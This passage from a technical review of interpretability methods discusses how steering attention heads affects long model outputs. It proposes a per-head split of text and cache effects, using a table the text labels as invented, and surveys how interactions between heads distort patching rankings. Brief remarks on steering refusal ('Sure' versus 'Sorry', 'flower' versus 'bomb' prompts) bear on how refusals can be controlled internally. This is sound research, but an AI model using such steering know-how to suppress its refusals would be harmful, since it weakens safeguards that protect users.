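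If the positions where steering changes the text cluster in the first few tokens, the text can sustain most of the refusal. If they occur throughout, steering keeps changing the text, but that alone wouldn't demonstrate a lasting state in the cache, because the vector also acts directly at each position. An experimenter could separate these two effects by repeating the comparison with earlier positions steered but the current one unsteered.

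Averaging also weights these positions differently than GCM does. A change from "Sure" to "Sorry" and a later change from "help" to "assist" each count as one position, although the first decides whether the model refuses. The size of the logit difference affects their contributions, but it doesn't measure how much either word changes the rest of the response.

### A per-head split

A direct way to find out how a head controls a long response is to measure how much of its effect remains when an unsteered model takes over. None of these studies splits the effect of individual heads into a text part and a cache part, but the replay run suggested for Prefix Steering could be adapted to do so. The experimenter would steer one head while the model reads the prompt, fix the first 1, 5, 20 or 60 tokens of the response, and rate the continuations from all four combinations of steered and unsteered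 text and cache.

Suppose the opening head and the steady head both look successful in ordinary steering, with these invented results after the first five tokens:

| Rate of verse in the continuation | Opening head | Steady head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered text, unsteered cache | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Steered text, unsteered cache | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Steered text, steered cache | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Each head has a total effect of 0.60, of which 0.55 (92%) survives for the opening head and 0.12 (20%) for the steady head. The rest of the steady head's effect requires the altered cache, but we would need the fourth cell to measure the altered cache's effect with ordinary text.

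This would change what a researcher concludes from the ranking. Giving an unmodified model the first five words of the steered response would reproduce most of the opening head's effect, so it would be misleading to say that this head controls the model's style throughout the response. The same test would reproduce little of the steady head's effect.

The experiment would be feasible for a short list of heads. Testing 80 heads with 50 prompts, four stopping points and four cells would take at most 64,000 continuations, compared with the 810,000 responses Sankaranarayanan and colleagues generated for their grid search. A more serious problem than the amount of computation is that one head may be too weak to change the writing at all. The researcher would then have to steer a group of heads, and a head's contribution could depend on which others are in the group.

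### Heads that depend on other heads

This problem already affects the ranking. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to score a head. The first runs the original prompt and replaces the head's output with its value from a contrasting run, as GCM does. The second runs the contrasting prompt and restores the head's output to its value from the original run. The two scores differ by an interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it. The formula for this interaction has the same form as the one for text and cache, with the head's output in place of the text.

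The researchers tested both scores on the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. Inserting the head with the largest insertion effect raised the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 2.58. Removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth among removal effects. Nine heads that help the model detect and use the repeated name ranked higher for removal (2nd to 26th out of 144) than for insertion (19th to 139th). These heads can do little unless other heads are also processing a repeated name.

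GCM could miss heads for the same reason. A head that helps choose rhymes, for instance, might have no effect when the rest of the model is preparing to write prose. Insertion would give it a low score, even though it might matter once other heads have switched the model to verse. Running GCM in both directions would help find such heads.

The interaction depends on how much the prompts change the head's output, how much they change everything that bypasses the head, and how nonlinear the later layers are. With prompts that differed only in a singular or plural word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. With less similar prompts on the naming task, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. GCM's closely matched prompts should therefore reduce the problem, but changing one word from "flower" to "bomb" may still change the activations a lot.

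Scores for individual heads can also fail to predict the effect of patching a group. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads known to take part in the naming task, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, an interaction of about −2.5 between the two groups. The 118 heads raised the logit difference when the 26 were intact but lowered it when the 26 were patched.

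GCM partly checks for this by generating responses with groups of different sizes. But each group consists of the heads with the highest individual scores, so the search tries a low-scoring head only together with all the heads that scored higher. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) also reports that a head's role depends on other heads, and that models contain several sparse groups that are each sufficient for a task, so there may be no single correct list of heads.

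Other methods select heads as a group. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) trained a mask to choose 32 heads jointly, and patching them changed whether three models reported the position of an injection. *Slaying the Hydra*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, patches random sets of heads and learns which sets have the largest effects, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. On five tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as ranking heads by exact individual patching. All five tasks measure a single answer position, so they don't test whether the method can find heads that control long text.

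A group search for long responses could use GCM's score as its objective, but it would still combine heads that set the opening with heads that act later. To tell them apart, researchers could run the per-head split on the selected group, steering all the heads and then leaving out one at a time. A head contributes through the text if leaving it out changes the opening words but has no effect once those words are fixed. It contributes through the cache if leaving it out still makes the continuation less poetic when the opening words are fixed, at least while the other heads are steered.
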